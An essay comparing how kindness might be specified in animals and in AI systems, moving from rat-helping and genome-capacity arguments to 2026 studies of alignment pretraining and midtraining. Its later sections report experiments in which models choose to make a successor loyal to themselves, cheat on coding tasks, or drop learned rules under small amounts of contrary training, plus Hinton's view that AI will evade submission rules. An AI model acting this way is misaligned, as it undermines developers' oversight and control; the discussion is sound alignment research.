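The fostered rats show why it matters to state what is specified and before which experience. A white rat that has lived only with hooded rats helps hooded strangers and mostly leaves white ones in the tube. If genes supplied a list of whom to help that included white rats, the fostered rats should have freed the white strangers. The results can be explained by a rule that a rat helps rats of a given kind if *t* ≥ *θ*, where *t* is the time it has spent living with that kind and *θ* is some threshold.

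The rule contains nothing about white or hooded fur, so it would work equally well for a strain bred last year that no ancestral rat ever met. A desert ant finds its way home by a similarly general method. It wanders over bare ground until it finds food, then heads straight for its nest. Carruthers explains that it keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction, using the sun and something like a count of its steps. The ant needs only this method before it sets out. No gene could contain the route home, because that depends on where the ant has walked that day.

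The adult rats must have had the rule before their two weeks with a hooded cagemate, though not necessarily at birth. To apply the rule, a rat needs some way of sorting others into kinds, perhaps by smell. The experiments don't establish how it does this, and nobody has measured *θ*.

Changing the rats' companions varied *X* but not the rat itself. To find which features of the rat contain the rule, researchers would have to change the rat and keep its companions the same. A few results come close to this. Rats given midazolam, which made them less anxious without altering their upbringing, stopped freeing cagemates. Adolescents freed hooded strangers even though they had no more experience of hooded rats than adults had, so the schedule of development may change the threshold.

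### How much wiring a genome can specify

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. In *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared how much information the genome can hold with how much such a list would require. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is recorded as one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to one another. Specifying which of roughly 86 billion cells a connection leads to takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. The table compares this with the same calculation for a roundworm, *C. elegans*, whose nerve cells biologists have mapped completely.

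| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Most the genome could hold | 200 million bits | 6.2 billion bits |
| Nerve cells | 302 | About 86 billion |
| Synapses | About 7,000 | About 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | About 8 | About 36 |
| Bits to name every target | About 58,000 | About 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The worm's genome has more than enough room for a complete list of the worm's neural connections. A list of the connections in a human brain would be nearly 600,000 times too long for the human genome, even if every letter of DNA were used for it.

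This rules out a genome that lists an adult's connections one by one, but not one that produces elaborate wiring from short rules. For example, the rule "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" would specify about 172 billion connections in a brain of 86 billion cells. Zador believes that much of what animals do is innate, and that evolution has had to compress it into rules of this sort. The size of the genome is therefore an argument against theories in which genes specify in detail which people, actions and situations kindness involves, but not against a built-in tendency to be kind.

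Rules can also produce knowledge that they don't contain. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes a computer model that Shimon Ullman and colleagues published in 2012. The model starts with a detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labels whatever did the moving as a probable hand. Once it can recognise hands, it combines them with a built-in face detector, on the assumption that people tend to look at what their hands are doing. It then learns to tell where someone is looking, without having been given the concept of a gaze.

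A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 essay criticising shard theory, guesses that a few thousand lines of simplified computer code could describe all our built-in rewards, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions of lines. The difference between these guesses is about the size we would expect from Zador's calculation.

### Built-in social rewards

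Steven Byrnes has a detailed theory of what those few thousand lines do in people. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out with more or less random connections and learns all our concepts during our lifetime. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains specific circuits laid down by genes. It supplies the reward function, which makes food good when we are hungry and pain bad, and also includes rewards that concern other people.

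The two parts have to be connected somehow. A woman may feel a pang on learning that her friend has lost his job, but the brainstem has no concept of a job. Byrnes suggests that the connection forms in stages:

1. The steering subsystem has crude detectors for things such as faces and voices, and these set off built-in reactions.
2. The detectors also draw attention to whatever set them off, so that the learning subsystem is thinking about the person and not about lunch.
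3. Other circuits learn to predict the built-in reaction from what the learning subsystem is thinking at that moment.
4. Later the thought is enough to set off the reaction, even when nobody is there.

Attention matters in the second step because the predictors associate the reaction with whatever is on a person's mind. If a child's attention stayed on a biscuit when his sister screamed, he might learn to be upset by biscuits.

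For kindness, Byrnes's most important proposal is a circuit that makes us enjoy the pleasure of people we like and the suffering of people we hate. If such a circuit exists, one built-in reward produces either compassion or spite, depending on whom someone has come to like. The motive would be specified before experience, but experience would determine much of whom it applies to. Byrnes thinks that the same circuit makes us want others to like and admire us, and that this leads people to follow the norms around them. The circuit might therefore also affect whether people judge that they ought to help.

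Byrnes's reasons for regarding the wish for admiration as innate are less convincing than the mechanism. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he observes that children want admiration very early, that adults want it even from people who can do nothing for them, and that the wish seems to be universal but varies in strength and is almost absent in some psychopaths. A learned wish could have all these properties. The adults who admire a baby also feed her, so she receives admiration and food together for years. Learned wishes, like innate ones, also vary in strength from person to person.

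Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, but much less confident about particular social circuits, which he calls oversimplified at best. The writer in Asterisk finds the theory promising but "far from validated in its details". Some findings fit it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the built-in circuits. We would expect this if evolution's specific instructions were located there, although the variety of cells doesn't show that they compute rewards. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. This is a built-in social reward, but seeking company isn't concern for others, and sceptics suspect it is why the rats opened the tube.

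Byrnes also sketches how a brain could contain a rule for choosing a particular individual. Goslings follow the first suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot. In the sketch, a crude built-in detector responds to anything roughly mother-like during those hours. Each time it responds, it trains a separate recogniser on the object the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the recogniser permanently stops learning. From then on, its output is used to reward the gosling for being near that object.

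This sketch of imprinting uses all five features of a learner. The starting state includes a vague detector, a bias of attention favours what the gosling can see, a learning rule tunes the recogniser, the schedule sets when the imprinting period begins and ends, and the reward function accounts for the rest of the behaviour. Nothing in the gosling specifies a goose in any detail. Byrnes offers the sketch as an exercise and says he hasn't studied the research on imprinting closely. It shows that such a rule could be simple, but not that goslings work this way.

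His sketch of small children's fear of strangers may be closer to the rats. A built-in circuit produces fear whenever an unknown adult is near. If the adult stays a while and nothing bad happens, the child's predictors learn to predict safety, and that prediction switches the fear off. Similarly, a rat might be wary of all other rats until it has lived with their kind. This would explain why adults freed hooded strangers when a divider kept the two apart. On that account, a rule about whom to fear is specified before experience, and helping follows when fear doesn't prevent it.

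### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't attach a reward directly to most of the things people care about. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn concepts such as "death" and "my family" during their lives, and these probably form in the cortex, at places that nobody could predict from the genes.
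2. A circuit that detects when someone is thinking of her family would have to connect to the cells that represent it.
3. So genes can't specify such a circuit in advance.
4. So people's concern for their families must come from simpler built-in machinery together with learning.

Turner draws the idea from the design of AI. An engineer who wants a program to value trees can't write code before training that reads the program's estimate of how many trees there are, because she doesn't know how it will represent trees. Cells in the retina, by contrast, are in predictable places, so genes could build a detector for round, baby-like faces and connect it to a reward.

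Turner argues that people's concern for one another is not explained by a circuit that genes direct to the place where the concept of a person usually forms, relative to the areas that handle vision. The brains of people born blind are organised very differently, he says, so their concept of a person would be somewhere else, and they would lack any concern that depended on such a circuit.

A critic who reviewed the essay for the website where it appeared thinks this overlooks the order in which brains evolved. Circuits for fear, hunger and attachment existed long before the cortex. The cortex learned to predict the body's signals from the beginning, so each concept became tied to the old circuits as it formed. For instance, the thought of an armed man brings on bodily fear, and this doesn't require genes that identify the concept of a weapon. In reply, Turner asked for evidence that the genome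 influences abstract concepts in this way. The critic's example doesn't supply it, since a person could learn the connection between weapons and injury like any other fact.

Genes might also link a concept to a reward without specifying in advance which cells will represent it. If a built-in detector responds roughly to faces, the cortical cells most often active at the same time probably represent people, and a learning rule can strengthen their connections to a reward. Byrnes's predictors work more or less like this. A blind child could form the same connection through voices and touch. So Turner's third step is sound if "specify" means fixing the connection in advance, but false if it also covers fixing a process that will reliably make the connection later. Turner accepts that genes indirectly help to specify the whole adult brain, so the remaining disagreement is about how precisely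 such a process can target a particular concept.

Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz, which included the discovery that a chick's pecking develops out of movements it makes inside the egg. That criticism seems a poor reason to lower the estimate. Lehrman showed that calling pecking innate leaves its development unexplained, but this doesn't mean that development can't connect a reward to a concept.

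If Turner is even roughly right, no gene contains an instruction to help strangers in trouble. People could have built-in rewards tied to cries, faces and perhaps touch, but they would have to learn that a letter from the bank can mean trouble. People who learn different concepts would then care about different things, even if their built-in rewards were identical.

### What selection leaves to learning

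Evolution could fix a useful trait in the genes or leave it to be learned. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan studied these options with a computer simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 simulated organisms had 20 brain connections, each set by a gene to present, absent or undecided. There were 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to set the connections as present or absent. An organism benefited only if all 20 were right, with no benefit for getting only some of them right.

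Each organism had 1,000 trials during its life to learn its undecided connections. It set them at random on each trial and kept the right combination if it found it. Its expected number of offspring depended on how early this happened, through the formula 1 + 19*n*/1000, where *n* is the number of trials it had left. An organism born with the right combination had 20 times as many expected offspring as one that never found it.

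At the start, half of the genes were undecided and a quarter were of each fixed kind. An organism with even one wrong fixed connection could never succeed, so only about three in the thousand had any chance. But those that succeeded left many more offspring, and over the following generations the wrong settings almost disappeared. Without learning, an organism that was nearly right would have done no better than one that was entirely wrong, so selection could not have favored it. Learning gave nearly right organisms an advantage because they could find the remaining correct settings.

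After 50 generations, undecided genes still made up nearly half of the total. An organism with only five undecided connections needs about 32 trials on average to find the right combination, and by the formula it can expect about 97 per cent as many offspring as one born with everything right. Selection therefore does little to fix connections that an organism can learn so quickly. Inman Harvey later argued that chance also explains much of why the undecided genes persisted, because in a small population the genes of a few lucky early learners, including the undecided ones, spread to everyone.

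Nothing in the simulation resembles kindness, and its world never changes. In a changing world, there is a stronger case for leaving some settings to be learned. If a rat were born with a preference for helping a particular strain, that preference would be wrong whenever its colony moved or mixed. A rat that learned the preference from its companions would correct it within a week or two. We might therefore expect selection to fix the reward for helping companions and leave animals to learn who their companions are. That is a prediction about real animals, and the simulation only shows that the process behind it can work.

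### Objections to the question

Babies hear, taste and move before they are born, so a claim that something is specified before experience has to name the experience. A duckling's preference for its species' call, for example, is specified before it hears a hen, but only after it has heard its own voice in the egg. Some structure does seem to need no experience. Marcus cites a study from 2000 in which researchers bred mice whose nerve cells could not signal across synapses, the main route by which experience reaches the brain. The basic structure of their brains formed anyway, but the mice died at birth, so nobody could find out what behavior that structure would have supported.

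Two people who choose different starting points for "before experience" can both be right and still appear to contradict each other. For example, a girl who starts school at five may already be fond of small children. This may be exactly what her teacher wants to know, but it does not support an argument from evolved drives, because she has had five years in which to learn it. That argument needs features that exist before anyone has treated the child well or badly.

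Features that appear late are hard to classify wherever we draw the line. Puberty comes years after birth, yet its timetable may be largely in place at conception. We can count a timetable as specified if nothing in the stated experience alters it, but that is often hard to establish. Carruthers mentions research linking a father's absence from the home to the age at which girls begin to menstruate. He leaves late-developing knowledge out of his survey because maturation is so hard to separate from learning.

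"Specified before experience" is certainly close to Carruthers's "unlearned", and a sceptic could say it is just a longer way of saying "innate". Its main advantage is that anyone who uses it properly has to say what was specified and before which experience. "Before it lived with a hooded rat, this white rat already had a rule for choosing whom to help" gives no reason to conclude that all rats have the rule, that it evolved for that purpose, or that nothing could change it. If people shorten the phrase to "kindness is specified", the old confusion will return. "Specified" also suggests a written plan in the genes, and biologists increasingly doubt that there is one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) argues that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. Here the word covers whatever is fixed by the stated time, whether by genes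 or by the womb.

Griffiths and Gray would add that a dependable environment determines an outcome as much as anything inside the organism does. In nature, the first large moving thing a gosling sees is its mother, so goslings could evolve to follow her without inborn knowledge of what she looks like. The formula includes experience, so the question allows for this, but someone who listed only the five features could badly misjudge what a learner would become. Harlow's isolated monkeys presumably had the same built-in rewards as any other rhesus monkey, but those rewards were not enough to make them sociable.

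## Where kindness could be specified in an AI system

A developer can build the same AI learner many times and change only its rewards or its early experience, which nobody can do with a child. This should make it easier to find out what is specified before experience in an AI system than in a child. The simplest systems to examine are agents that learn from reward, because their reward function is separate from the rest of the agent.

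### Evolved rewards and learned behaviour

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind let a reward function evolve while the agents that used it learned how to behave. The agents moved around a grid in groups of five, collecting apples worth one point each.

In one game, Cleanup, waste built up in water some way from the apple field, which slowed the apples' growth and eventually stopped it. An agent could leave the field to clean the water, but cleaning earned it nothing. In the other game, Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so agents that picked a patch bare destroyed it for everyone. In both games, an agent could give up one point to make another agent lose 50.

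Each agent learned from a total reward,

*r* = *r*<sub>E</sub> + *u*(*f*).

Here *r*<sub>E</sub> stands for the points the agent earned in the game, *f* for the points that all five agents had earned recently, and *u* for a very small neural network that turned those points into an extra reward. Depending on its settings, *u* could make other agents' success rewarding, punishing or neither. Learning changed how the agents behaved, and over a longer period, a process like natural selection changed the settings of *u* by making slightly altered copies of the settings that did well.

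| Reward function | Partners | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Game points only | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Game points only | Matched by recent cooperation | No better |
| Each agent has its own *u* | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own *u* | Matched by recent cooperation | High in both games |
| All five agents share one *u* | Random | High in both games |

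With random partners, an agent whose own reward function made it clean would feed four others and fall behind them, so selection worked against that reward function. Matching let cleaners play with other cleaners. When all five agents shared one *u*, its selection depended on the group's total, so a reward function that made agents work for each other could spread. Both arrangements did about as well as a reward that Hughes and others had designed by hand in earlier work to penalise unequal earnings.

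The reward function was in place before each game, and the agents learned to clean. But the two weren't fully separate. When Wang and colleagues replaced an unsuccessful agent with a copy of a successful one, the copy kept the learned behaviour as well as the reward function, as if a rat were born able to open a door that its mother had learned to open.

The settings that evolved also depended on the game. In Cleanup, a simple reward for other agents' success was enough. Harvest seemed to need something more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from picking too much. Since partners changed at random, concern for some agents over others would have brought no advantage, so the experiment reveals little about range. The agents were also given the exact number of points everyone had earned, whereas people usually have to work out how others are doing.

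A designer who builds in such a reward by hand has to decide how strong to make it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common version, in which an agent's reward mixes its own points with the average for its group. Suppose that cleaning costs one agent two apples and gives each of the other four agents one more. The group gains two apples, or 0.4 per agent. If *w* is the weight on the group's average and 1 − *w* the weight on the agent's own points, cleaning pays only when

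−2(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* > 0,

which means that *w* must be above about 0.83. An agent that gave equal weight to both would leave the water dirty, even though its designer had built in some concern for the others.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a method for inferring agents' level of altruism from recordings of their behaviour, rather than assigning it in advance. The scale runs from −1, for an agent that values harming others as much as its own welfare, through 0 for indifference, to 1 for an agent that values others' welfare as much as its own. If the method is reliable, it could help to tell motive from behaviour. But it assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone it meets, so no single value on the scale could describe the white rats that freed white strangers and left hooded ones in the tube.

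### Maternal instincts and guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who simulated with Steven Nowlan how learning can guide evolution, is now well known for his warnings about AI. In August 2025, Fortune reported his view that AI will eventually want enough power to threaten people, and that companies should therefore give their models "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to the Greek news site Madata, he admitted that it was not yet clear how to do this technically.

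Geoffrey Hinton repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026, telling an audience that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, and that this was "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*).

The proposal is for a motive that is directed at humans and stronger than the system's concern for itself. It does not specify which feature of the learner should contain this motive. A reward for people's happiness is one candidate, but Byrnes's example of the forcibly drugged person shows how badly that could go. According to BetaKit, Hinton wants developers to train the instinct into their systems, which would make it learned. In El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, he talks about training data instead, and asks whether anyone would teach a child to read with the diaries of serial killers. So he has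 used one slogan for both training the motive into a system and choosing its training data carefully, which could have quite different effects.

Hinton also wants AI systems to keep their commitment to people even when they can modify their own programming, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which adds that researchers have no reliable way to ensure this. In his essay on niceness, Soares argued that a system reflecting on its aims might drop its concern for people as an inconsistency. Hinton's answer, as Madata reports it, is that most such systems would not want to remove the instinct because they would not want us to die. This is reasonable if the concern is already strong and clear, but it doesn't help with a system whose concern is weak or depends on something accidental, such as seeing a face.

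The comparison with mothers also leaves open whom the system would care about. Most mothers care far more about their own baby than about the baby next door. A system with the same motive might be devoted to its owner and indifferent to everyone else, so Hinton would have to specify the range of its concern separately.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. The Decoder reports that he wants engineers to build systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. Two of the guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Others would be simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them, especially when holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks these guardrails would be the machine's equivalent of instincts and drives.

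The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. Hinton wants to give up on keeping advanced AI submissive, since he expects it to get around any such rule, while LeCun makes submission a requirement. The proposals also differ in what they would specify. LeCun's guardrails limit which actions a system can take, whatever it has learned. A guardrail could stop a household robot from injuring the old woman on the stairs, but it wouldn't make the robot pick up her oranges unless someone had given it that objective. If empathy is only a guardrail, it rules out some harmful actions but gives the system no motive to help.

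Guardrails must also refer to things in the world. "Don't swing your arm around when people are nearby" requires the robot to recognise people, which it will probably have learned to do from examples. Turner described the same difficulty for genes, which can't be connected in advance to a concept that forms later. Engineers can train and test a detector for people standing near a robot arm. "Submission to humans" is much harder, because someone has to decide which humans count when two of them disagree.

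### Before which experience?

A language model's experience could be said to begin at any of several points. A developer starts with a network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random. Pretraining adjusts the weights, and many developers then add midtraining, a shorter period of similar training on selected documents. Post-training follows, and then people start to use the assistant.

| Stage about to begin | Already in place | Experience still to come |
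|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights, the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting it, the aim of predicting text | Everything people have written that the developer includes |
| Post-training | Languages, concepts, and a large range of characters that the network can imitate | Example dialogues and rewards |
| A conversation | The assistant's usual conduct | What the user writes |

A story about a kind machine is experience for the initial network but part of the starting state for the assistant that post-training produces. Similarly, the calls a duckling hears in the egg are experience for the embryo but part of the starting state for the hatchling.

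Using the symbols from before, and leaving out attention and the schedule for simplicity, pretraining turns the initial state *S*<sub>0</sub> into a new state,

*S*<sub>1</sub> = *G*(*S*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub>),

and the assistant's kindness then depends on that state and on post-training:

*K* = *F*(*S*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>).

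The pretraining text counts as experience because it is *X*<sub>1</sub>, but it also counts as an endowment because it affects *K* only through *S*<sub>1</sub>. One person could therefore call the assistant's kindness learned and another could call it innate, with both describing the effect of the same documents.

People disagree about which biological process pretraining resembles. In his paper comparing the size of the genome with the brain's wiring, Zador suggested that training artificial networks corresponds to evolution as much as to learning, and that "supervised learning" could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". Quintin Pope, who co-proposed shard theory, has argued that training is much more like learning within a lifetime. Training changes a network's connections directly, while evolution could change only the genes that build a brain and its rewards, and the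 brain then did its own learning.

Pretraining resembles evolution in that it comes before the assistant exists, and every copy of the assistant starts from its results. But pretraining draws on human writing, including arguments about how people should treat one another, which no genome contains. A model can also store much more than a genome. Even a fairly small one, with 6.9 billion weights at 16 bits each, holds up to 110 billion bits, about 18 times as much as the human genome. So pretraining can pass on detailed ideas that a child has to learn after birth, such as that a letter from the bank can mean trouble. The model already has that concept when post-training rewards it for helping someone with such a letter.

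For a designer, whether text from an earlier training stage still affects the system's behavior after a later stage matters more than which comparison is better. Researchers can test this by changing the text and keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) suspected that an assistant trained on stories and articles about dangerous AI might behave like the AI in them. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch. They left the web text unchanged for one version and removed most of the discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, that showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

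They then gave each model questions with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own. Some questions matched the situations in the invented documents, and others came from a textbook that the documents hadn't covered. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

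| Text about AI | Questions that matched the documents | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training. When they were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models copy what they read.

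Removing bad examples helped, which partly supports Hinton's remark about the diaries of serial killers, but adding good examples helped much more. Tice and colleagues point out that in their good examples the AI often considers the bad action and rejects it. A model trained without examples of such choices may have little to guide it when it has to make one.

Choosing between two written options is very different from treating people well, though, and the post-training was simple. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers used the same invented documents to midtrain a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One version got 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another got the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third got neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems,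 with no safety training.

The three versions came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had no consistently different effects. The three versions also did about equally well, on average, on tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating. One of the conversation tests measured sustained concern for human well-being, which is closer to kindness than what most of the other tests measured. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored higher on that test than the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

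OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about AI misbehaviour may draw a model's attention to the subject, whichever way the stories end. They also note that 340 million tokens of text may have been too little, or may have come too late. (A token is a word or part of one.)

### When the text comes

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether timing matters. They had another model write short reflections on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, in the first person as an assistant and guided by a written list of values. Some models got the reflections from the start of pretraining, some only in midtraining, and some not at all. The early and late groups were trained on the same reflections, and all the models received the same post-training.

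In moral dilemmas that training had not covered, the larger models with early reflections chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than those with late ones. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models put learning and creativity first. In smaller models with less pretraining, the gap in the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Late reflections made models at least as resistant to people who tried to trick them into harmful answers.

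So the same text affected a barely trained network differently from one already trained on hundreds of billions of words. Imprinting in goslings likewise depends on the timing of an experience as well as its content. Tice and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Models trained on the good examples throughout pretraining later chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models trained on a tenth as much of this material at the very end. The two studies used different texts and tests. It may be especially important that Tice and colleagues' documents mostly described AI systems from outside, while the reflections were in the assistant's voice.

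Early reflections reduced risky choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training dialogues expressed the same values in a similar way. Minder and colleagues also removed every post-training example that cited a particular item on the list of values. Models with early reflections still cited it, at 21 per cent of their usual rate on average, while models without reflections never did. This is good evidence that something from pretraining carried over to the assistant without being taught again. The results don't fully support their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining, because they tried only one kind of post-training and did not use reinforcement learning.

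### What later training can undo

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override a motive learned from text. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading ships to routes. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules based on fairness, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then post-trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples alone did not distinguish between the two.

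When the motives later pointed to different ships, models that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter for profit. After this change, the same kind of model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. It could still recall the rules, and its answers in conversation still favoured them over profit. Similarly, a tenant may believe that neighbours ought to help each other and still refuse to help.

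Without the 2 per cent, models kept choosing the charter's ship as its price rose, but with it they increasingly gave up the charter. Baines and colleagues also taught models five of the charter's seven rules by example and relied on the midtraining text to teach the other two. One model followed those two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the charter. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The smallest model they tried, with 4 billion weights, behaved the same however much of the text it was trained on.

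These motives concern fictional shipping rules, and ordinary human writing may have given a model much more support for being kind. The study closest to kindness is *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), which trained a model on about 2,500 invented reports that linked concern for animals with good results, then gave it 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management. Another AI model graded the answers. The model trained on reports scored 77 per cent, against 40 per cent for a model trained instead on questions with compassionate answers.

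The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first model had learned from about 27 times as many tokens about compassion. After 5,000 examples of ordinary post-training, the two models scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, so the advantage had gone. However, training on the reports, which never mentioned humans, also made the model more compassionate towards humans than training on similar documents about urban planning did, and that effect survived some ordinary post-training. Concern that spreads from animals to people would be a hopeful sign that kindness can extend beyond the subjects of the training documents, although grading a model's answers is not the same as observing whom it helps.

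### Rewards after pretraining

A developer can also specify part of kindness in the rewards used in post-training. If people score an assistant's replies by how much they like them, the reward is like that of the girl who was pleased only when people thanked her. An assistant could earn it by helping people or by flattering them. A reward based on how people fare afterwards would be closer to what we want, but how they fare is much harder to measure.

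Rewards can also favour one motive without anyone intending it. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues rewarded dispatchers for correct choices in cases where the fair choice was also the profitable one. Among models that answered without reasoning first, reading the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points when they learned from examples. All of these models favoured profit, perhaps because finding the cheapest ship is simpler than applying seven rules. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

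According to a post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pretraining has only a minor influence on whether a model's aims match its developers', and post-training matters much more. OpenAI's experiment fits this view. In most of its tests, conduct improved during reinforcement learning, even though the rewards were for solving problems in mathematics, code and reasoning. Minder and colleagues' results fit it less well, because changing the amount of safety material in post-training had little effect on which values their models followed.

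### The two arguments without "innate" and "learned"

The argument from evolved drives can now be put more exactly:

1. People come to care about others partly because of rewards and ways of understanding others that are in place before anyone has treated them well or badly.
2. AI systems do not start with those features, and developers do not yet know how to supply them.
3. Nothing else in the training of AI systems will give them a lasting concern for people.
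4. So AI systems will not be kind by default.

The argument from human text becomes:

1. A network that learns to predict human writing comes to represent kind people and what they do.
2. Post-training can make an assistant behave like such a person.
3. This disposition can last through later training and extend to situations that the training did not cover.
4. So AI systems can acquire kindness.

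The first premise of the argument from drives is plausible, since a baby who found nothing about other people rewarding would probably not come to care about them. But it is hard to say exactly which features matter, because adults have already cared for every child in an experiment.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one such feature is the kind of empathy Soares described in his essay, which comes from using one's own mind to understand someone else's. They guess that it arose because our ancestors needed to predict one another and each had a brain much like the others'. A network starts without a humanlike brain, so it can't take this shortcut.

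This supports the second premise for the initial network, but the premise is less clearly true of the assistant. If Marks and colleagues are right, the assistant is one of the characters that the network learned to produce from human writing. The same machinery that predicts how a kind woman would answer a frightened friend also produces the assistant's reply. This connects modelling others with acting, although the connection arose differently in humans. It doesn't guarantee kindness, because the same machinery can produce a character who enjoys the friend's fear.

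In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to people who hope to raise an AI like a child. They accept that culture has shaped human values. They think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that all are equal before him, helped end most slavery. But they argue that culture had such effects because of how it interacted with "our exact brain makeup". Another species would have responded differently to the same events, and its history would have increasingly diverged from ours.

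The general point about interaction is right, and the experiments with language models support it. The same reflections had different effects early and late in pretraining, and the same charter changed the behaviour of large models but not of the smallest one. The effect of a text depends on the learner, so even if kind text helps to produce kind people, it does not follow that it will produce a kind machine.

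But interaction doesn't imply that a different learner will turn out worse. In Wang and colleagues' games, selection among matched partners, selection of a shared reward function and a reward designed by hand all led to high group scores, so different routes can reach similar results. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against expecting human features in a machine by comparing AI to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without skin or blood. The comparison also suggests that a machine might act kindly without human empathy.

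They could reply that engineers design a robot arm to lift things and can see whether it does, whereas training rewards a system for looking kind during tests. That reply is strong, and it shifts the disagreement from where a system starts to how it is trained. Even Byrnes accepts that a system which only imitates people is not ruthless by default, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a language model may need a concept of kindness. The main disagreement is therefore about the third premise of each argument, which concerns whether a disposition learned from human text can last when later training rewards something else, and whether it will guide conduct when kindness requires giving something up.

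So far, the evidence supports the doubters more when the text comes late and in small amounts. In one case, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens about the charter, and in another, 5,000 ordinary examples removed the advantage gained from the reports about animals. The evidence is less settled for text that comes early. After further training on chemistry, Minder and colleagues' models with early reflections followed their values less closely but still did better than the others. Minder and colleagues do not know whether this advantage would survive reinforcement learning.

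A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether human kindness is well represented in their early text, and then reward both for a task in which neglecting people raises the score. If both neglected people equally after this training, that would be strong evidence against the argument from text. If the model whose early text represented kindness well kept helping people even though this lowered its score, the argument from drives would need a different third premise. OpenAI's experiment was close to this test in the scale of its training, but it rewarded the model for solving mathematics and coding problems, which usually involved nobody to neglect.
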